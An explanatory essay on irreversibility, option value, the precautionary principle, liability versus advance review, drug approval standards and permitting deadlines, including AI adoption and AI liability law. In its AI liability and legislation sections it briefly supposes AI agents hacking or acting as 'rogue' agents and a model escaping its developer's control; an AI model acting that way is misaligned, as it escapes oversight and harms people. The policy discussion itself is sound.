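Dixit and Pindyck (1994) applied similar reasoning to companies. A firm that could build a factory holds something like a financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a set price. Building the factory uses up that option, so the factory should earn enough to cover the option's value as well as the cost of construction.

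In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) modeled a project whose costs and benefits both change unpredictably over time. Under reasonable assumptions, they found that a firm should wait to invest until the benefits are twice the costs. This result assumes that the opportunity will still be there later. A firm that expects a competitor to take the opportunity first has much less reason to wait.

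The two kinds of option value are easy to confuse. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that Arrow and Fisher's version measures the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's measures the net advantage of waiting. For the marsh, the first is $36 million and the second is $34 million, and the difference is the $2 million cost of the delay. An agency that counts the $36 million as a benefit of waiting still has to subtract that cost.

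The prospect of learning also does not always favor caution. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result holds for all-or-nothing choices, but it can fail when the town can choose how much of the marsh to drain. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the result applies more widely than economists had recognized. It does not hold, however, if people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

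### Waiting can be irreversible too

The marsh example has so far assumed that the town can return to its original plan after a year, but a delay often makes that impossible. A patient may die before a board approves a drug, and a species may disappear while officials debate how to protect it. Waiting has a $34 million advantage in the marsh example, so the town should build now if a year without the port would do more than $34 million in permanent damage, perhaps because young families would leave and not return.

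Both sides of a dispute can often claim option value. Someone who wants to cut carbon emissions immediately can point out that much of the carbon dioxide will stay in the atmosphere for centuries. An opponent can reply that money spent on a specialized power plant cannot be recovered if climate change turns out to be milder than expected. The OECD accepts that both environmental damage and policy costs can be irreversible. Anyone who argues for waiting because an action is irreversible therefore also needs to explain what people will permanently lose by waiting.

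### The precautionary principle

Many environmental laws and treaties include a precautionary principle, a rule for how governments should act when the evidence of harm is incomplete. Its weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. This is an argument against waiting to take protective measures, and it is hard to disagree with, since people insure their houses without being certain of a fire.

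The strong form of the precautionary principle is an argument for delaying the risky activity itself. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. It puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. Read literally, this bans a new product until somebody proves it safe. Unlike the option-value calculation, the ban doesn't depend on whether the delay will reveal anything or what people will lose in the meantime.

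The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people often discover what is safe by trying things. A society that forbids every trial until someone can guarantee the result gives up that knowledge, along with the new medicines and wealth that would have made it safer. Wildavsky preferred to invest in the ability to recover from mistakes. This is good advice when people can notice and survive their mistakes, but much worse advice when a mistake could go unnoticed or kill them.

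John Graham and Jonathan Wiener argued in *Risk versus Risk* (1995) that attempts to reduce one risk often increase another, which may be a different kind of harm or fall on different people. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein extended this argument to the precautionary principle. A strong version would forbid nuclear power because of accidents, coal because of pollution, and doing without electricity because people would freeze. If every option carries some risk, the principle rules out all of them, including doing nothing. Sunstein argues that it seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

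Some defenders reply that a sensible version of the principle applies the same standard to the precaution as to the activity. A government could then close a nuclear plant only if the closure did not threaten comparable harm. That answers Sunstein's objection, but it requires the government to estimate both risks, which is most of the work the principle seemed to let it avoid.

### Japan after Fukushima

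In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and several reactor cores melted. The government gradually stopped the country's other reactors, and by May 2012 none were running. They had supplied about 30% of Japan's electricity. Power companies burned more fossil fuel instead, often in old and expensive plants.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, studied the rise in electricity prices after Japan closed its nuclear reactors following the Fukushima accident. They found that people used less electricity and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident itself, though the abstract of a later version of the paper dropped that comparison. A better comparison would be with the number of deaths to expect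 from keeping the reactors open, because the government closed them to prevent another accident.

The government also ran huge campaigns to save electricity, which may have mattered more than prices. Each region's savings target depended largely on how much nuclear power it had used. In 2011 the Tokyo area had a target of 15%, while Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, had none. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) measured how many more people died in extreme temperatures than in mild ones, and whether this gap widened where the targets were higher. It also tracked deaths after each hot spell, since heat sometimes kills people who would have died a few days later anyway. It estimated that the campaigns led to nearly 7,710 early deaths a year, mainly in hot weather.

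Reduced use of air conditioning is a plausible explanation for these deaths. Officials told households to set air conditioners to 28°C, or to use a fan instead if they could. In the first summer after the accident, the average setting in the Tokyo and Tohoku areas rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C.

Neidell and colleagues found no increase in summer deaths from higher prices, whereas He and Tanaka found that summer was the worst season. He and Tanaka attribute only 10% to 30% of the fall in electricity use to prices, and most of the rest to appeals, publicity and social pressure. That would reconcile the results, but it also means that the 7,710 deaths came from one particular response to the shortage. A campaign that told older people to keep their air conditioning on might have saved most of the same electricity with far fewer deaths. Regions with high targets may have differed from the others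 in ways that He and Tanaka could not fully control for. And the tsunami would have caused some shortage even if every undamaged reactor had kept running.

Stopping a reactor for inspection counts as waiting because engineers can look for faults and then restart it. Whether the wait is judged worthwhile depends on how quickly they learn something and whether the assessment counts the deaths that occur during the shutdown.

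### Germany's permanent closures

Germany also began by waiting, taking eight older reactors offline for testing days after the Fukushima accident. By May 2011 it had decided to close them permanently and to shut the other nine by 2022. That decision replaced a reversible pause with a closure that would be very hard to undo.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. To estimate how much less coal Germany would have burned with the reactors still running, they trained a machine learning model on electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and the hourly operation of power plants. They then used it to predict each plant's output with and without the closures. Comparing pollution before and after the closures would have been misleading, because Germany more than doubled its renewable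 capacity over the same years and the output of its coal plants hardly changed.

They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, at a cost of about $12 billion a year. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) breaks down the figure:

| Effect of the closures | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|
| 1,100 extra deaths in Germany from air pollution, at $7.9 million each | $8.7 billion |
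| 36 million more tons of carbon dioxide, at $50 a ton | $1.8 billion |
| More expensive electricity | $1.6 billion |

The same article estimates the benefit of avoiding accidents and nuclear waste at about $3 per megawatt-hour, or about $160 million a year for the 53 million megawatt-hours lost annually.

When the study appeared in a journal, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered their estimate of the cost to €3–8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution deaths. They concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of nuclear accidents to think the closures worthwhile.

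WePlanet (2026), a campaign group that supports nuclear power, gives a much higher death toll. It attributes 24,000 early deaths to the closure of all 17 reactors, assuming that fossil fuels, overwhelmingly coal, replaced almost all the lost electricity. That is about 30 deaths for every million megawatt-hours lost, compared with about 21 in the 2020 study. Most of the difference in the totals arises because WePlanet counts many more years and reactors.

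The most important uncertainty is what Germany would have done if it had kept its reactors open. The study assumes it would have built just as many wind and solar farms, but supporters of the phase-out often see closing reactors and building renewables as a package. If Germany had built fewer renewables with its reactors open, the closures would have caused fewer deaths than these estimates suggest. The figure of 1,100 deaths from air pollution is also a statistical estimate, so doctors can't identify the individual victims.

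If an accident would do $1 trillion of damage, closing the ten reactors at a cost of $12 billion a year would make sense only if they had at least a 1.2% chance of such an accident each year. At the lowest of the later cost estimates, €3 billion a year, and with €1 trillion of damage, the required chance falls to 0.3%. The world's reactors have had two accidents of the worst grade in about 20,000 reactor-years, which suggests a chance of about 0.1% a year for ten reactors. That is a crude guide, but anyone defending the closures would need to explain why these reactors were several times more dangerous than average, or why an accident would do even more damage.

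In 2015, 81% of Germans still supported the nuclear phase-out. The Toulouse article suggests that a single televised disaster affects people much more than deaths scattered around dozens of power plants. Ethics boards face the same imbalance when they compare a harmed participant with patients who never got a treatment. In Germany, though, this imbalance led the government to overlook deaths caused by a precaution.

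### When the worst case is ruin

A small chance of a huge loss and a large chance of a small one can have the same average loss, but treating them alike can be a mistake if the huge loss would end everything. Nassim Taleb and colleagues (2014) defend the precautionary principle for such cases. Someone who takes a 1% risk of ruin 100 times has about a 63% chance of being ruined, however much they gain from the times they survive. Wildavsky's advice to recover from mistakes doesn't help here, because they can't learn from the disaster or make up for it later.

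Taleb and colleagues would limit the precautionary principle to harms that could spread around the world and be irreversible. They think it applies to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear power, whose dangers they consider better understood and more local. Many people would reverse those judgments. Major scientific reviews have found the modified crops on the market to be about as safe to eat as ordinary ones, and critics doubt that planting them could ruin the world. The argument is strong once everyone agrees that a risk is ruinous, but it doesn't settle which risks are.

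The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) proposes a different limit on precaution. He would choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when people have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about the gains they would give up, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. These conditions avoid a ban on everything that might go wrong. For example, the rule does not apply to a promising cancer drug, because patients care a great deal about the possible gain. It gives little help when several options could end in catastrophe.

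Information is more valuable when a risk is poorly understood, which is a good reason to pay for research before taking an irreversible step. But poor understanding doesn't make waiting more useful if nobody learns anything in the meantime. If people could learn about a technology's dangers only by using it on a small scale, a complete ban would prevent them from learning.

### How fast should an economy adopt AI?

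Economists have used the same reasoning to ask how quickly to adopt a technology that may be very productive and very dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can each switch to AI. AI improves faster than the old technology, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster comes, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Misuse does more damage when AI is more capable.

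In the simplest version, where AI suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − G)]

The left side is what the sector gains today, where N and O are its output under the new and old technologies. On the right, μ is the probability that AI is the disastrous kind. If it is, the disaster arrives at rate λ, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The square brackets contain the long-run loss to a sector that gets stuck. Such a sector loses its old output, which would have grown at rate g, and suffers yearly damage of δ times its AI output, which grows at rate G. The discount rate, ρ, converts future losses into today's money.

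Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that AI is disastrous, and assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. By their formula, that chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. As the risk falls and AI improves, more sectors should switch to AI, starting with those where a disaster would do the least harm.

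In the paper's main example, full adoption should take about 40 years if AI raises the growth rate from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%. The formula also implies that when AI grows faster, the safest sectors should start earlier, after about nine years instead of 18, while dangerous sectors should wait longer. With a discount rate of 4%, a dollar of yearly damage has a present value of $71 if it grows at 2.6%, but $500 if it grows at 3.8%. If the damage would be small compared with AI's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

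These timetables are illustrations, not forecasts or targets. In the example, AI starts out no better than the old technology, which is one reason even safe sectors wait so long to adopt it. The results are also very sensitive when growth is close to the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that the inputs are hugely uncertain and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. They leave out risk aversion, which Charles Jones found to be crucial when a technology might cause human extinction. If AI would speed up medical research, the deaths it could have prevented during a 40-year rollout would be another irreversible loss.

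The model supports regulation more clearly than it supports any particular speed of adoption. Companies will adopt AI too quickly if they keep the profits and other people bear much of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For instance, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that temporarily banning AI in the most dangerous sectors can work better than leaving the choice to companies, as long as regulators have some idea which sectors those are.

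Whether waiting is worthwhile depends largely on how society learns about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that people learn just as fast whether AI is running the whole economy or none of it. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before adoption is widespread. That seems reasonable for a danger that researchers can demonstrate in a laboratory. It is less convincing for a danger that appears only when millions of people rely on a system, because a total ban would then delay adoption without revealing the danger.

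In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology whose expansion nobody can reverse. People learn both from using it more and from letting time pass. The paper proposes an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that changes as evidence arrives. The regulator bases the cap on how fast it would expand the technology itself, given what it knows at each point. A company may expand more slowly without penalty, but not faster.

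The cap works even when the company knows more than the regulator. A company that gets an outsized share of the gains, or bears too little of the harm, will normally want to expand at least as fast as the regulator would. If it holds back, it probably has bad news or expects to learn something important, so society benefits from letting it slow down. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy has a better worst-case guarantee than the cap, whatever the company's source of information. Among policies with that guarantee, the cap is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace midway. The argument still holds if researchers use the extra time to make the technology safer.

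The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and stop the company at the cap. Both may be difficult with AI. The model also has only one company. If several companies were racing, each might rush to the cap despite its doubts, because holding back would give its rivals the lead. The slowdown that protects society in the model would then be much less likely.

*Radical Optionality* points out that early AI rules may stifle innovation or lock in mistakes, while late rules may come after governments have lost the chance to act. It recommends building the capacity to govern AI now, before anyone knows exactly which rules will be needed. This is a sensible use of option value, because a government can later use trained inspectors and good incident reports to address whichever danger turns out to be real.

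## Is it better to approve risky acts in advance or to penalize harm afterward?

Waiting periods, permits and ethics boards work before an action takes effect. A government can also let people act without approval and make them pay for any harm they do. Economists call advance review "ex ante" control and liability afterward "ex post" control. Liability's main advantage is that it delays nobody, but it prevents harm only if the prospect of paying changes what people do beforehand.

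### When each method works

The standard comparison is the economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). In it, the choice depends on whether the actor knows more about the risk than the regulator does, whether the actor could pay for the harm, whether victims would manage to sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Suppose a company with $1 million in assets runs a plant that has a 0.2% chance each year of exploding and doing $100 million of damage to its neighbors. A safety system costing $50,000 a year would halve that chance. On average, it would prevent

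0.1% × $100 million = $100,000

of damage a year, so it is well worth buying. But the company can't lose more than the $1 million it has. The system reduces its own expected payments by only 0.1% × $1 million = $1,000 a year, so it won't buy it, however harsh the law. A regulator who refuses to let the plant open without the system solves the problem.

A company with $100 million would have good reason to buy the system if victims could make the company pay. If the danger were a slow leak that made people ill years later, perhaps only one victim in four could prove the cause. The system would then save the company $25,000 a year, half its price. Courts could bring the total damages back to $100 million by quadrupling the award to each victim who proved the cause, but they would have to know how many other victims there were.

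Liability works better than regulation when the regulator knows too little. If only one of ten rich companies stores anything explosive, a regulator who can't tell them apart and orders all ten to install a safety system makes them spend $500,000 a year to prevent $100,000 of damage. Under full liability, only the company with the explosives would buy the system. Courts also act only when something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to examine every company.

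Shavell (1983) argued that existing law roughly follows this pattern. Activities that governments mostly leave to the courts tend to suit liability, while many hazards to health and the environment need direct control.

Compulsory insurance can sometimes replace the regulator. If the small company had to insure itself for $100 million, an insurer that could inspect the plant should charge about $100,000 a year less once the safety system was in place. The company would then buy the system. Compulsory insurance is still a form of advance review, because a plant can't open if no insurer will cover it. It also works badly for dangers that are too new or too large for insurers to price.

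### The case for using both

In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell shows that neither regulation nor liability alone normally produces the right amount of care. Regulators lack information, and companies discount harms they may never have to pay for. Using both is generally better.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen's *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* gives a reason to regulate in advance that applies even to rich companies that victims can easily sue. Under negligence law, a company pays only if it took less than reasonable care, and it may not know in advance how much care a court will require. A little doubt can make the company overcautious, because slightly more care removes most of the risk of losing. With a lot of doubt, extra care makes less difference to the verdict, so the company may take too little. A minimum safety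 rule can correct this. The rule should be less strict than if it were the only safeguard, because the threat of a lawsuit still encourages care beyond the minimum. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later completed the proof by adding one mild assumption.

Money can't fully compensate someone for death or a serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that this can also justify combining the methods when potential victims can affect their own exposure to the risk.

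Liability can also block activities that should go ahead. In the 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine helped drive most of its American makers out of the market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund that compensates injured children without proof that the maker was at fault.

### The 1962 drug law

Drug approval is the best-studied test of advance review. Before 1962, an American company had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it if the agency didn't object in time. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Although an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the drug off the American market under the old law, Congress tightened the law in 1962. Companies then also had to prove that a drug worked and wait for the agency's approval, however long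 it took.

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the classic critique of the 1962 US law that required companies to prove a drug worked before selling it. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs a year containing a new chemical from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman's model, based on the size of the drug market, predicted no such fall. He also reasoned that if the old system had let through many useless drugs, their sales should have dropped as doctors learned they didn't work. He saw little sign of this, and estimated that the law did as much net harm to patients as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines.

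The law was probably not the only cause of the fall. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States, but it also fell about threefold in Britain, where regulators did not yet demand proof that drugs worked. If the American industry's productivity would otherwise have declined as much as the British one's, the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, while the total increase was about sixfold.

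Defenders of the law also argued that most of the missing drugs were unimportant, but the figures only partly support this. New chemicals fell by 60%, almost as much as new combinations and copies of existing drugs, which fell by about two-thirds. The law was therefore not mainly removing copies, though not every new chemical is a medical advance.

Peltzman's evidence that few drugs were useless is weaker, because doctors can go on prescribing a useless drug for years, especially for illnesses that get better by themselves. The 1962 law also required the FDA to review drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. The law very likely deprived patients of some good drugs, but it's much less clear that they lost more than they gained.

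*Peltzman Revisited*, which uses more recent evidence, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits to health and the economy. A pandemic is an extreme case, because each week of delay does so much harm. But strict review can also increase the kind of harm it is supposed to prevent because, as the paper points out, patients who can't yet get an approved treatment often turn to ones that the FDA doesn't regulate, which may be unsafe or useless.

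The case of the painkiller Vioxx suggests that lawsuits could not easily have done the FDA's job. The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck could afford the $4.85 billion settlement it agreed to, but heart attacks are common, and patients couldn't easily tell whether the drug had caused theirs. Trials revealed the danger, and a company that expects only lawsuits has less reason to run them. The case also shows why approval shouldn't replace liability, since the FDA had missed the harm.

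### How much proof should a drug need?

A regulator that reviews drugs in advance still has to decide how strict to be. By convention, trials are designed so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Suppose companies test 200 drugs, half of which work, and the trials detect 80% of those. The regulator would approve 80 good drugs and two or three useless ones. If it raised the 2.5% limit to 25%, it would approve about 98 good drugs and 25 useless ones from the same trials.

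The looser standard approves about 18 more good drugs and 22 more useless ones. It is better if withholding a good drug does at least 1.2 times as much harm as approving a useless one. That is very likely for a fatal disease with no treatment, and much less likely for a mild one that doctors can already treat.

Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat did this calculation for 25 of the deadliest diseases in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). They used U.S. data on the harm each disease does, and varied both the trial size and the standard. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best standard was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times looser than usual. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, which is stricter than usual.

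The exact percentages depend on how much harm a useless drug does. Besides causing side effects, it can waste money and draw patients away from trials of something better, and counting those losses fully would favor stricter standards. But the main finding, that a standard of proof that is right for some diseases will be too strict for others, doesn't depend on precise numbers.

### Can liability restrain an AI agent?

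When an AI agent carries out an order in seconds, whoever gave the order has no time to reconsider. But the agent's developer and the business that deployed it made their design choices long before. If they expect to pay for the damage, they may add a delay or require a second signature for the riskiest actions, and they probably know better than any official which actions those are. This is a good argument for liability, which could create friction where it is needed without a regulator having to design it.

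Penalties after the fact work less well on the principal. The finance director who misreads a spreadsheet and sends $1 million to the wrong account already has strong reasons to avoid the mistake, and the threat of a lawsuit won't prevent it. A leader who successfully uses AI agents to seize power will control the courts that were supposed to hold him responsible.

Some harms would also be too large for any developer to pay for, and payment can't reverse deaths. If an agent helped to cause a million deaths, valued at $10 million each, the damage would be $10 trillion. A developer with $100 billion could pay 1% of that, the same share as the small company with the exploding plant.

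Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become disasters. Suppose a careless practice causes 1,000 minor incidents for every disaster that does $100 billion of damage beyond what the developer could pay. Adding $100 million to the damages for each minor incident would make the developer face the full expected cost. But a court would have to estimate that ratio, perhaps without data from past disasters, and the method fails if the disaster happens before any minor incidents.

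American law may not cover even ordinary harm by agents. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the main hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. It is also unclear whether the developer or the business using the agent should pay. Weil warns that an agent could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law."

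### Proposals for AI law

The Trump administration prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute (Ball, 2025), also relies on the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, and is meant to avoid a patchwork of precautionary regulations. The advantage is that judges respond to harms that have already happened. But LawAI told senators that courts may be slow to respond and that existing law will do too little to deter malicious misuse.

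Several bills would make it easier to hold AI companies liable. One from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would cover hacking by AI agents. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley wants developers to answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further by holding developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, has a model bill that would do the same for catastrophic harm, and victims would not have to prove the model was defective.

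Such strict liability avoids arguments about what counts as reasonable care, but it can't make a developer pay money it doesn't have. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would at least address developers that have disappeared or gone bankrupt. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a business sued over its use of an AI system could ask a court to dismiss the claim only if the developer is available and solvent.

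The main bill for advance review is the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, which would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. In October, Politico published a weaker draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, writes that the draft would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

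The Commerce Department would have to prove all this to a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would not defer to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking it.

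One reason to make the government go to court is that officials can use an approval step against companies they dislike, as the Interior Department's treatment of wind and solar projects shows. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft partly because the executive branch had targeted the company. But requiring proof of an imminent risk is a poor way to prevent such abuse. A pause is most useful while people are still finding out how dangerous a model is, and by the time the government could prove that an escape was imminent, it might be too late to stop it. A court could instead be allowed to order a short pause on weaker evidence and require stronger proof for a longer one.

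The FRONTIER Act would set standards for evaluators and license them, whereas Anthropic's draft bill would let them certify themselves and be paid by the developers they examine. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators under Anthropic's draft to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits, much as ethics boards might if researchers could choose among them. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws. Its head of federal affairs, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says the draft omits some things the company would like to see in law.

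Many lawmakers want both methods, a combination the economic models support. Trahan sponsors the FRONTIER Act and wrote the CLAIM Act. A Senate draft from September combined a legal duty of care with a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are preparing bills on independent testing and on liability (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*). But even a thorough audit before release would not catch the finance director's mistake, because the model would be working properly and the fault would be in the order.

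## Do deadlines on reviewers work?

Advance review does less damage to good projects if it has a deadline. A *shot clock* gives a reviewer a fixed time to decide, such as the two years that Congress set for environmental impact statements in 2023. How well a shot clock works depends largely on what happens when the time runs out.

### What happens when time runs out

A busy reviewer has little reason to meet a deadline if nothing happens when it passes. English councils are supposed to decide major planning applications within 13 weeks. *An accelerated planning system* (Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities, 2024) reports that they met this deadline for only 21% of applications in the summer of 2023, and that the median decision took about 28 weeks. Making reviewers publish their decision times adds some embarrassment for being late, but they can improve the figures without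 getting faster. In England, a decision made after the deadline has often counted as on time if the applicant agreed to an extension.

If the remedy for a missed deadline is a lawsuit, the applicant has to pay lawyers, wait for a judge and perhaps face the same officials again next year. Reviewers who expect few applicants to sue can miss deadlines with little risk.

The department proposed a ten-week service for large commercial buildings, with a higher fee that councils would refund if they missed the deadline. It recognised that once a council had refunded the whole fee at ten weeks, it would have no further financial reason to decide. One alternative was to refund half the fee at ten weeks and the rest at 13.

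*Deemed approval* puts the most pressure on reviewers, because an application counts as approved unless they refuse it by the deadline. If lateness carries no penalty, an official who thinks there is a 20% chance that a building would flood its neighbors can wait for a drainage study. Under deemed approval, she will probably refuse on the last day, so the rule may lead officials to refuse projects they would have approved after a longer review.

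### Rushed drug approvals

Under a 1992 law, drug companies began paying the FDA fees for reviews, and the agency agreed to decide on 90% of new drugs within six months for priority drugs and 12 months, later ten, for the rest. A drug is not automatically approved if the FDA misses the deadline, but if the agency kept missing its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid its reviewers. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. The average is longer than the deadline because many drugs need more than one round of review.

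Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in the New England Journal of Medicine, investigated whether this hurry let more dangerous drugs through. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They found that serious safety problems later emerged in 14% of the first group and 3% of the second. The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce the numbers. One of its officials also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

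Carpenter accepted that the FDA had found mistakes, then corrected them and added newer data. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives the revised result for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 approved on deadline, 15% were later withdrawn or given a black-box warning (the FDA's strongest), compared with 5% of the 226 others. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result a lot. The two sides also seem to have counted deadlines differently, since 88 out of 314 is not a vast majority.

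Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) re-examined the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, using 1,034 drugs approved since 1950. They showed fairly convincingly that the deadlines changed when decisions were made. Approvals of priority drugs bunched in the sixth month only after the deadlines began, and when the standard deadline moved from 12 months to ten, the bunching moved with it.

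Their evidence on safety is weaker. Among 337 newer drugs, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, after controls for the disease, the year and the company's experience. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data set still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they fixed both problems, the link between late approval and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency was partly defending itself, but the errors still weaken the original finding.

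Reviewers may also rush without a formal deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals surge at the end of the month, before holidays and especially in December, and that drugs approved in these surges later cause more harm. They estimate that 1,400 to 9,000 lives are lost a year, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). They found no evidence that the December drugs were harder to review, and think that officials were trying to finish pending work before time off. These findings make it more plausible that hurried approvals are dangerous, but they also suggest that abolishing the FDA's formal deadlines would not stop reviewers from rushing.

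If the deadlines caused the whole gap in the revised 2008 figures, they would have led to about nine extra drugs with serious problems over 13 years. But patients also got more than 300 new drugs sooner, though the deadlines were not the only reason reviews got faster. This could well be a good trade, unless one of the nine was as widely used as Vioxx.

### Antennas and building permits

American cities and counties decide where phone companies can put antennas, but they face two kinds of federal deadline. A 2012 law requires them to approve minor changes to existing towers, and under Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules, a request counts as granted if they don't decide within 60 days. For a new small antenna, they have 60 days if it goes on an existing structure and 90 days if it doesn't. If they miss that deadline, the company has to go to court instead.

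CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, has asked for deemed approval for both, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Wireless Industry Wants FCC to Cap Local Permitting Fees, Impose Shot Clocks*, and in 2025 the FCC invited comments on the idea. The commission's June 2026 proposal for cables and other wired networks is milder. JSI's *FCC Moves to Address State and Local Delays and Fees* explains that 120 days of silence would create a presumption that the local government was unlawfully blocking service, which it could try to rebut. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often companies rely on deemed approval for towers, so it is hard to judge whether extending the rule would achieve much.

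California has had a similar rule for development projects since its Permit Streamlining Act of 1977. Developers seem to have used it rarely, at least at first. Bronowski (1991), in *Is Permit Streamlining Act a New Protection Or a False Hope?*, describes its first successful use in the city of Los Angeles, for a shopping project in Venice in 1990, and that approval went to appeal.

The act also requires public notice before silence can count as approval. In *Mahon v. County of San Mateo* (2006), a California Court of Appeal ruled against a landowner because the county's notice was not the kind the law required. In a more recent case, a city attorney declared a housing project approved three days before the planning commission was due to hear an appeal against it. The attorney's reason was that the city had missed the time limit and held too many hearings. Opponents sued in Santa Barbara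 Superior Court, arguing in part that neighbors had not received proper notice.

Deemed approvals may be rare because officials who fear them decide on time, so a low count doesn't prove that the rule is useless. They may also be rare because developers don't trust them. A bank may hesitate to lend against an approval that nobody signed and a neighbor might overturn. California's recent changes, including the 2025 law that made deemed approval of housing easier to claim, may have made such approvals more common.

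The state has also set deadlines for reviewing the building permits that a developer needs after the project itself is approved. But firsttuesday Journal says that when reviewers miss a deadline, the application is "deemed complete", which means the builder has no more paperwork to submit but still doesn't have a permit.

### When silence means yes in France

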